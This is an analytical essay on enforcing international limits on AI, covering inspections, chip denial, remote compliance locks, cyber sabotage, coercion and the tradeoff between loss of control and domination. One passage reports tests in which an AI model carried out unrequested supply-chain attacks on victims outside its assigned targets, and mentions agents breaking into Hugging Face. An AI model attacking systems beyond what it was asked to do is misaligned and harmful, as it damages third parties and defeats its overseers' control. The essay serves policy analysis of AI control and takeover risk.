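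On paper, challenge inspections move much faster. The executive council has 12 hours to stop one it considers frivolous or abusive, by a three-quarters majority. After the inspection, the inspected state sees a draft of the final report within 20 days and can propose changes. If the council concludes that the accuser abused the process, it can consider making that state pay. A similar rule for AI would discourage governments from using accusations to delay a competitor.

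The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, and require its provider to reduce a serious risk or take the model off the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's answer. In an emergency, it can restrict a model first and hear the provider afterwards. EU judges can cancel a fine or change its amount. An appeal does not automatically suspend the Commission's decision, so the provider has to ask the court separately for a suspension.

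An AI company accused under a treaty could have fewer rights than under either system. Only states are represented in the treaty body, so the company would depend on its government to defend it. The government might give up the company in exchange for something it wants more, or defend the company even if it is guilty. A treaty could reduce this problem by letting the company submit evidence directly and by having a technical panel publish its conclusions before the states vote.

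### Responses to uncertain evidence

An enforcer can investigate an alarm without punishing anyone. In the paper mill case, the verifier first asked the company for an explanation, as Baker and colleagues suggest. They also cite arms control research that recommends a permanent commission of experts from both sides, whose only job is to clear up doubts and preserve the agreement. Such a commission could deal with most of the 105 alarms in the earlier example without publicly accusing anyone.

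If doubts remain, the enforcer can inspect more chips or interview more staff at the suspicious site. The IAEA similarly makes nuclear plants recount all their material, which is slow and expensive. Baker and colleagues think the expense also encourages the accused to keep better records. After that, automated checks could give more detail than a yes or no, and people could begin to examine the company's declarations, starting with employees who already have access to them.

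Baker and colleagues reserve precautionary pauses for extreme cases, but if the enforcer puts reversible steps first, a short pause may belong before an inspection of code by a rival's inspectors. The owner can restart the chips after two days and receive compensation, but the inspectors can't forget the code they have read. Pausing a hospital's chips would be different because some of the harm would be permanent.

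Whether a pause is worth its cost depends heavily on how reliable the evidence is:

chance of a violation × benefit of stopping it > chance of innocence × cost of the pause

After one alarm in the earlier example, the chance of a violation is about 4.5%, so the benefit would have to be at least 21 times the cost. After two independent alarms, it would need to be only about a fifth of the cost. Someone who thinks a violation could lead to human extinction will judge the benefit to be more than 21 times the cost and will want to pause all 105 sites. Compensation would not change that person's mind, but the enforcer would have to pay for about 100 mistakes, which would give it a reason to buy a better detector.

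Baker and colleagues also mention partial penalties, which would deter a party from committing many small violations that are each hard to prove. Basing these penalties on a single alarm is risky. If every flagged site paid 4.5% of a $100 million fine, the enforcer would collect about $470 million, and innocent sites would pay 95% of it. Repeated alarms at the same site are better evidence, but only if they have different causes, since the weather simulation could set off the detector every month.

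Compliance locks need a special rule because the verifier could otherwise penalise the accused before the hearing by letting a licence lapse during the investigation. The verifier should have to keep renewing the licence until the case ends, unless someone authorised to order a pause does so in writing and for a fixed number of days.

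## Whether the power to disable AI projects can be confined to that use

A right to a hearing helps only people whom the enforcer formally accuses. Whoever can stop AI projects could also use that power, or threaten to use it, against people who have not broken any limits. How easily they could do so depends on how they stop projects. A government could deny a project chips, lock its chips remotely, sabotage its computers or bomb its data centre.

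| Means | Reach | Reversibility | Visibility | Possible targets unrelated to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denying chips | Any buyer that relies on the supplier, but not chips already delivered | Sales can resume, but the buyer has lost time | High, because the rules are usually public | A competitor's industry or army |
| Locking chips remotely | Every chip with a lock, wherever it is | A new licence restarts the chips | The owner notices at once, but the public may not | A hospital, bank or ministry with the same chips |
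| Cyber sabotage | Any network that the attacker can enter | Varies, because deleted data and broken machines may be lost for good | Low, because computers also fail for ordinary reasons | Power grids, banks and newspapers |
| Physical attack | Any building that the attacker can find and hit | None for the people killed, and years to rebuild | Very high | Almost any building |

All four act on machines. A project that has copied its model to another country can continue there on other chips.

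A physical attack does the most harm, but it is the hardest to misuse in secret. After the missile strike on Al-Shifa, Sudan appealed to the UN and the factory's owner went to court. The victim of cyber sabotage may never learn of the attack. AI labour would also change cyber sabotage more than the other three methods, because hacking is mostly skilled work at a computer, while a bombing still needs aircraft and crews.

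Governments already use chip denial on a large scale. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Baker and colleagues point out that the US controls cover more than a dozen countries and affect harmless uses as well as the military ones they are meant to prevent. Chinese companies have found ways around the controls. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that China gets 24% of its AI computing resources from chips rented abroad and another 22% from smuggled chips.

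In November 2026 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for overseas data centres that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of compute. Korea JoongAng Daily reported that within weeks the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had abandoned a $150 million deal for data centre capacity in Indonesia, and its competitor Zhipu AI faced a delay to its next model. The official notice, quoted in Financial Express' *How US is tightening AI chip rules after the Nvidia spy scandal*, says the restrictions will make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models. The rule depends on where a company has its headquarters and how much computing power it rents, not on its safety practices.

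### Threats that nobody has to carry out

An enforcer can gain a lot from a power that it never uses. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that the power to hurt is most useful when it is held in reserve, because the other side will give something up to avoid the harm. A target should accept a demand if

(chance of harm if it refuses − chance of harm if it complies) × size of the harm > cost of complying

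Suppose locking a country's AI chips would cost it $50 billion, and its government estimates a 12% chance of a lock if it refuses a demand and a 2% chance if it complies. Complying reduces its expected loss by $5 billion, so it should accept any demand that would cost it less than that, such as a trade concession. If it complies and no chips are locked, a court that examined the log of shutdown commands would find no evidence of the coercion.

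Requiring several states to approve a shutdown weakens this kind of blackmail. If the other states would support a shutdown over a trade dispute only one time in ten, the threat adds one percentage point to the risk of a shutdown instead of ten, and the country should concede no more than $500 million.

An enforcer also has a reason to restrain itself. A threat works only if the threatened party expects to be safe when it complies, a condition Schelling called assurance. If the enforcer also locks chips over trade disputes, a country has less reason to obey the limit on AI, because it may think it will lose its chips anyway. Someone who cares only about preventing loss of control over AI should therefore also want the power to lock chips to be used only for enforcing that limit.

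Threats of sabotage are harder to limit in this way, because each state decides for itself when to attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the risk of war as high if states restrain each other through such threats, and low under an agreed halt.

### SWIFT and the control of central points

A threat to cut someone off is strongest when the target has no alternative. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain why international networks often leave people without one. Newcomers want to connect where others already have, so a few hubs end up carrying most of the traffic. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). Doing either takes suitable laws and agencies, so some states that host a hub cannot exploit it.

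One of their main cases is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between thousands of banks. SWIFT doesn't move the money itself, but a bank that can't use it will struggle to do most international business. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. It could do this because SWIFT kept copies of its messages at a data centre in the United States. The public learned of the subpoenas in 2006.

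Exclusion came later, in March 2012, when SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with a new European Union regulation. The US Congress was also considering penalties against SWIFT at the time. The banks regained access in 2016 under the nuclear deal. When the United States left the deal in 2018, it warned that SWIFT could face sanctions unless it cut off the banks again. The European Union still supported the deal and had forbidden European companies to obey the American sanctions, but SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks anyway. This was a successful threat of the kind Schelling described, because the United States never had to carry it out.

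Banks founded SWIFT to replace the telex, but within four decades governments were using it to search for terrorists' money and then to exclude Iranian banks under the 2012 sanctions. Many governments supported both uses, so SWIFT's history is not simply one of abuse. A register of AI chips could be turned to new uses in the same way, and more easily. The chip industry already has narrow hubs in Nvidia and TSMC, and a licensing body would be another hub, to which governments had deliberately given the powers to monitor and exclude.

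Using a hub as a weapon also encourages people to avoid it. Russia began building its own bank messaging system in 2014, after Western politicians suggested cutting it off from SWIFT. Something similar may be happening with chips. Antena 3's *Beijingul a interzis un cip Nvidia în plină vizită* cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that Chinese companies will supply 86% of China's AI chip market by 2030. An enforcer that withholds chips for commercial advantage may therefore be unable to stop a dangerous project by withholding them later.

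### The dispute over Nvidia's chips

In 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, told Reuters that he was planning a bill that would create both of the powers Farrell and Newman describe. It would have regulators write rules for tracking exported AI chips and for stopping unlicensed ones from starting up. Foster and independent experts said that much of the tracking technology was already built into Nvidia's chips.

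China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip the company sold in China. In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator mentioned the American calls for tracking and claimed that unnamed "US artificial intelligence experts" had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. Even if the experts were right, that would not show that the H20 had a remote shutdown. Nvidia told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune (2025), that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

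Nvidia then argued against adding such features in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which called a built-in kill switch "an open invitation for disaster" because hackers could find and use it. It cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American plan for encryption with guaranteed government access, in which researchers soon found serious flaws. Nvidia also listed machines that contain its processors, including MRI scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems. As a chip seller, Nvidia has a commercial interest in avoiding controls on its products. A law could exempt the processors in scanners and cover only those made for large data centres, but this would not fully protect hospitals and transport authorities, which increasingly rent computing power from those data centres.

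American lawmakers dropped the remote shutdown, at least for now. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 for a version of the Chip Security Act that required neither location technology nor remote disabling, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). A semiconductor trade association that includes Nvidia still opposed the bill, calling its requirements untested and potentially unworkable. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, replied that prototypes already worked on Nvidia's H100 chips. It added that the industry was demanding proof that the technology works at a global scale while opposing the deployment that could provide it.

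Nvidia meanwhile developed its own tracking system, Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in December 2025. Data centres can install the software to monitor their chips. It can show where a chip is but cannot disable it, and customers could choose whether to use it, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in the region soon had to enrol to become official partners, a status that gives them preferred access to chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use the software, so that the Commerce Department could audit where their chips were. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and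 tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act, which was not yet law, would require advanced chips sent abroad to have a mechanism for tracking their location or monitoring inventories, but it would not let anyone switch them off. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require every advanced chip to check its operating licence before going online, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

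China has responded partly by refusing the chips. By May 2026 it had blocked sales of the H20 and the more powerful H200, even though Washington had approved them. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) lists several possible motives, including security worries, support for Chinese chipmakers and trade bargaining. Outsiders cannot tell how much the fear of a remote shutdown contributed. Even so, the dispute shows how hard it would be to persuade China to accept a compliance lock on safety grounds. American politicians have promoted chip tracking mainly as a way to stay ahead of China, and one of the leading sponsors already wants to add a licence check.

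### What Stuxnet hit

Cyber sabotage does not need a lock on the chip or the chipmaker's help. The best-known example, Stuxnet, is also one of the most narrowly aimed. Security researchers discovered the worm in 2010, and journalists have traced it to the United States and Israel, although neither has officially admitted responsibility. It spread between Windows computers, partly on USB drives, and did nothing more on nearly all of them. It interfered with machinery only where it found industrial controllers and motors arranged like those of the uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. There it changed the speed of the centrifuges and hid the change from the operators.

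In December 2010, the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. The operation apparently killed nobody. It delayed Iran's nuclear programme but didn't stop it. Iran replaced the machines, and its production of enriched uranium still rose that year. An attack that delayed an AI training run by a few months could be more valuable if it gave governments time to negotiate.

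Stuxnet spread far beyond the equipment it damaged. The security company Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by late September 2010, roughly 60% of them in Iran. The American oil company Chevron also found the worm on its network but reported no damage. The attackers had programmed Stuxnet to stop spreading on 24 June 2012, but people still knew how it worked, and criminals adopted one of the Windows flaws it had used. Kaspersky, another security company, reported that a quarter of the users who encountered an attack on a known software flaw in 2016 encountered one on that flaw.

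### AI systems that can attack networks

Building Stuxnet required detailed knowledge of one factory and probably years of work. If AI can do much of that work, more governments and companies will be able to carry out such attacks, and each attack will involve fewer people who might object. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that recent models exceeded the earlier trend on its cyber tasks.

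AI systems may also attack targets that nobody assigned them. In September 2026 the institute published tests of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with the company's filters against cyber misuse switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack on victims outside its assigned targets. Such an attack reaches victims by tampering with software they rely on. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did this in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

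Everything in these tests was simulated, and the rates would probably differ in other settings. But the results suggest what might go wrong if an enforcer sent such a system to disable an illegal data centre. If each operation had a 29.2% chance of spreading beyond its target, the chance that at least one of ten operations would do so is about 97%, or about 48% at the older model's rate. The attack on Hugging Face showed that OpenAI's agents could also break into real systems. Stuxnet's developers decided in advance which machines it would damage, whereas an AI agent chooses many of its steps as it goes.

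OpenAI has tried to control who can use these abilities. On 1 September 2026 it classified Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber risk in its safety framework. It said only a small group of testers would have access to the model's full cyber functions, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

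Restricting access is a sensible way to keep a dangerous tool from criminals, but it also concentrates power. OpenAI decides who belongs to the small group, and a government that wanted to enforce limits on AI would be an obvious candidate. A company or ministry that wanted to defend itself against Astra might have only the public version. Wider access would help defenders but also attackers, so neither restricting access nor widening it confines the power to enforcement.

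### Tools that can do less

Engineers can reduce the danger by building tools that have only one use. A location check, for example, can reveal that someone moved a chip but cannot shut down a hospital's computers. Location data has other uses, though, and a later law can add functions, as Foster's plan would. Nvidia publishes the code of Fleet Intelligence and customers install it themselves, so they could at least examine a new version before installing it.

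Another single-purpose tool could restrict training without giving anyone the power to turn chips off, or threaten to, after they are sold. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), a RAND paper, describes a "fixed set" design, in which a chip can exchange data at high speed only with a limited group of other chips. The owner could run small models but would struggle to join thousands of chips together for a large training run. The drawback is that the manufacturer has to choose the size of the group in advance. As algorithms improved, a group that was once too small to train a dangerous model might become large enough, and developers might also learn to train across slower connections.

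A general hacking AI has no comparable limit, because the skills that let it break into an illegal data centre also let it break into a newspaper's computers. Its operator can name one target, but the main protection is to restrict which networks the AI can reach, and the Hugging Face attack shows how that can fail.

Expiry dates work better for some methods of disabling AI projects than for others. An order to lock a chip can name the site and end after 30 days, but sabotaging a network may require breaking in long before anyone exceeds a limit, since attackers often need months to gain access. In February 2024, American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some US infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently in case of a conflict. China denied it. Such access can serve as a threat for as long as it exists, and when the legal authority expires, the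 victim has no way to confirm that the intruders have left. A law could forbid the enforcer to enter any network until an independent body finds that a limit has been broken, although this would make sabotage too slow for some emergencies.

Reversible measures limit the damage from mistakes, but they can make coercion easier because a milder threat can be more believable. Suppose a missile strike would cost a country $20 billion, and its government sees a 1% chance that the enforcer would launch one over a trade dispute. To avoid that risk, the government should make concessions worth at most $200 million. If the enforcer could instead pause the country's chips for a week, at a cost of only $3 billion, and the government saw a 20% chance of that happening, it should concede up to $600 million, three times as much.

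States could counter this by making an unjustified pause expensive for the enforcer. They could require it to deposit money in an account it does not control, and pay the owner from that account whenever an independent body found no breach. If the enforcer stood to lose $3 billion by ordering a pause over a trade dispute, the other government might put the chance of a pause at 2% instead of 20%, and the threat would be worth only $60 million.

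## Whether the reduction in AI risk is worth the added risk of domination

Deposits, quorums and single-purpose tools can make abuse by an enforcer less likely, but they cannot rule it out. Anyone deciding whether to support enforcement therefore has to weigh the remaining danger against the protection from uncontrolled AI. A simple way to do this is to assume that the future will end in loss of control, in lasting domination by people, or in neither. Restraint is then the better choice if

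fall in the chance of loss of control > *w* × rise in the chance of lasting domination

where *w* is how bad domination would be compared with loss of control. Someone who thinks they are equally bad sets *w* at 1. Someone who thinks domination is half as bad sets it at 0.5, and would accept up to two extra percentage points of domination to avoid one point of loss of control.

The numbers in these examples are invented:

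| Change in the chance of loss of control | Change in the chance of lasting domination | When restraint is better |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 10 points | Rises by 5 points | If *w* is below 2 |
| Falls by 3 points | Rises by 6 points | If *w* is below 0.5 |
| Falls by 5 points | Falls by 2 points | Always |
| Rises by 2 points | Rises by 4 points | Never |

People need to agree on *w* only if restraint lowers one risk and raises the other. Amodei's waiting period for every AI company might lower both. Restraint could also raise both. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) warns that a pause with an exemption for national security could push AI into the military, where there might be less oversight and less competent safety work.

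The formula leaves out the possibility that both disasters happen, since a dictator could later lose control of his own AI systems. It also doesn't account for the fact that preventing one disaster leaves more futures in which the other can occur. Suppose the chance of loss of control is 20%, and people use AI to dominate others in a tenth of the remaining futures, or 8% of the total. If safety work cuts the chance of loss of control to 10%, the chance of domination rises to 9%, even though no one has built an enforcer. The formula also leaves out war and the harm from delaying AI's benefits.

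### Estimates of the two risks

No known survey asks experts to compare these two risks. The closest is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which surveyed AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public in May and June. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and 10% if it progresses rapidly. With rapid progress, the median expert also gave about a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

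The difference of eight points is not a reliable measure of the benefit of restraint, because the experts compared slow progress with fast progress, not with what would happen if someone slowed AI by force. An AI-related catastrophe could also come from terrorists or a war, and an authoritarian government can fall. If the difference did measure the benefit, and *w* were 1, enforcement would be worthwhile as long as it added less than eight points to the risk of lasting domination. The forecasts suggest that rapid progress is bad for both safety and democracy. That supports the hope that restraint could lower both risks, but only if it doesn't require a powerful enforcer.

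Other sources help even less. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that 46% of the foreign policy experts surveyed expected only a few actors to be able to develop frontier AI in 2035, while 54% expected dozens of states and other groups to have that ability. If the majority is right, an enforcer would have far more actors to monitor. 80,000 Hours ranks AI takeover as the world's most pressing problem and extreme power concentration among the most pressing, but these rankings don't measure how likely either is.

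### How bad domination would be

Many people assume that *w* is below 1, because loss of control could kill everyone while a dictator would probably want some subjects. Davidson (2025) leans the other way in what he calls a rough research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*. He points out that developers can train AI systems to be kind and monitor them constantly, whereas evolution often favored selfishness in humans. He therefore expects the average AI system to meet human moral standards better than the average person does.

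But the values of whoever actually takes over matter more than the average. If an AI system seized power, its training must have failed, but perhaps only the part meant to make it accept human control, so it might still care about human welfare. A person who seized control of the world would probably be unusually ruthless, and might be sadistic or vengeful. Davidson also thinks a human ruler would be more likely than an AI to make enormous mistakes.

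He acknowledges several reasons for doubt. Nobody knows what future AI systems will value, and most of their training may reward them for finishing tasks rather than for being kind. A dictator who already had everything would have less reason to mistreat people. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that he and several others had earlier concluded that a human takeover would probably be better.

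Davidson's argument relies partly on the good behavior of AI systems in January 2025, well before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. His comparison also fits a coup better than an enforcement regime. An official who inherits control of an inspectorate need not be as ruthless as someone who plots to take over the world, so *w* might be lower for enforcement, although the job would attract ruthless people.

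### The cost of delay

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom examines how long to wait before launching superintelligence, counting only the interests of people alive today. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness. People have about 40 years left on average, but he calculates that they could expect to live about 1,400 years if superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the only choice were to launch now or never, they would live longer on average by launching, even if the chance that it would kill everyone were almost 97%.

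People can also wait while researchers make it safer. In Bostrom's basic model, the best delay in years is

(1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p* × (*m* + *r*) ÷ (*m* − *n*)]

where *p* is the chance of catastrophe if they launch now, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m* and *n* are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the bracketed number is 1 or less, they should launch immediately.

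Suppose the risk starts at 20%. If safety work removes 30% of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about 3.2 years. If it removes 90% a year, the best delay is 1.3 years, because the risk quickly becomes small. If it removes 5% a year, waiting isn't worthwhile, because too many people die in the meantime.

Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's yearly death rate of 2.5% is too high, because only about 0.75% of the world's people die each year. With a 0.75% rate, the best delay in the 30% example is about 6.7 years. Carlsmith's figure is better for estimating the effect of a short delay, because Bostrom's constant rate gives the right average lifespan but overstates deaths in the first few years.

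The answer also changes if future generations count. Bostrom says in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he set that question aside, and that it would matter to any overall judgement. Carlsmith suggests that humanity might face a 0.1% yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as nuclear war or engineered diseases. Delay would then be worthwhile if each year of it cut the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, made a similar comparison and was surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept an AI risk of a few per cent.

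These calculations leave out the risk of domination, which the table below includes. The table again assumes that the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by 30% a year, and that each year of enforcement adds a fixed amount to the chance of lasting domination. That chance is multiplied by *w*.

| Added domination risk per year × *w* | Best delay for people alive today, at Bostrom's death rate | Best delay for humanity's survival, at Carlsmith's background risk |
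|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 years | 12 years |
| 0.2 points | 3.0 years | 8.9 years |
| 2 points | 1.6 years | 3.4 years |

The people with the strongest case for a long delay should therefore worry most about how it is enforced. If they care mainly about humanity's future, they lose little by waiting, so even a small yearly risk of domination makes the best delay much shorter. It would be shorter still if that risk grew as the enforcer had to monitor more people.

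Safety progress may not be steady either. Bostrom expects it to be fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, when researchers can test that system directly. He therefore suggests moving quickly until then and pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads this as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. But Bostrom says his models alone do not support any particular policy.

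A late pause would be short, which would limit the time for abuse. But whoever enforced it might already have the most powerful AI ever built. An enforcer that stopped development earlier would have weaker AI to misuse, though researchers would learn less from each year of the pause.

### How the type of restraint changes the risks

Bostrom compares three ways to pause. A leading developer can use up its lead by pausing, which needs no enforcer. A government can impose a moratorium, which could last longer but increases the risk that its own leaders will use AI to seize power. States can also agree on a worldwide ban. If they verified it well and allowed no military exemptions, it might avoid some of the dangers of a national moratorium, but the apparatus behind it might eventually lead to global totalitarianism. A more limited option is for the United States and China to suspend large training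 runs for a fixed period, with inspectors confirming that their biggest data centres are idle.

A worldwide ban could also last much longer than anyone intended. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to entering cold water, which a swimmer can always put off for another minute. Competition would normally prevent endless delay, but a single international body with broad discretion could keep finding reasons to wait, and each extension would prolong the body's power.

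Carlsmith adds that time might help safety more reliably than it helps liberty. Researchers are unlikely to know less about alignment after a pause, but power could easily become more concentrated. He also warns that democracies might lose their lead if authoritarian states kept developing AI. Estimates of the added risk of domination should therefore include domination by a rival as well as by the enforcer.

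The tradeoff also depends on whether people could eventually overthrow a dominant power. Suppose enforcement cuts the chance of loss of control by 10 percentage points and raises the chance of domination by 10. If an overthrow has an even chance of succeeding, the chance of *lasting* domination rises by 5 points, and restraint is better if *w* is below 2. If the chance of success is only one in ten, the rise is 9 points, and *w* has to be below about 1.1. Automated police and soldiers would probably make an overthrow harder. This calculation leaves out the harm from temporary domination, which could also be terrible.

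### Carlsmith's judgement

Carlsmith calls power concentration his "most salient concern" about how restraining AI development could do more harm than good. He worries most about plans in which one country or coalition, even a democratic one, uses AI to gain military dominance and then uses that dominance to impose limits on everyone else. He is much less worried about ordinary domestic regulation, since governments already have the power to stop dangerous technologies.

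He nevertheless thinks people should work hard to be able to restrain AI if safety requires it. A few years might make a large difference. He thinks a year's wait would be justified if it reduced the risk by somewhere between a tenth of a percentage point and one point, and that the early years of a pause could easily reduce it by more. But he does not try to calculate the overall effect on power concentration, which he expects to vary between forms of restraint. He accepts that the dangers of the available options could outweigh their benefits even while a substantial risk of misalignment remained.

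The ability to restrain AI may be dangerous even if nobody uses it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that restraint will be necessary, and that it would then cut the chance of loss of control by 30 percentage points. On average, having the ability reduces the chance of loss of control by 6 points. If having it also raises the chance of lasting domination by 2 points, whether or not anyone uses it, building it is worthwhile for any *w* below 3. If the chance that restraint will be necessary is only 5%, *w* has to be below 0.75.

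Governments could lower the added risk of domination by starting with single-purpose tools such as power sensors, which would shorten the time needed to set up a pause in AI development. A general hacking AI would also be ready in an emergency, but it would add to that risk as soon as it existed.
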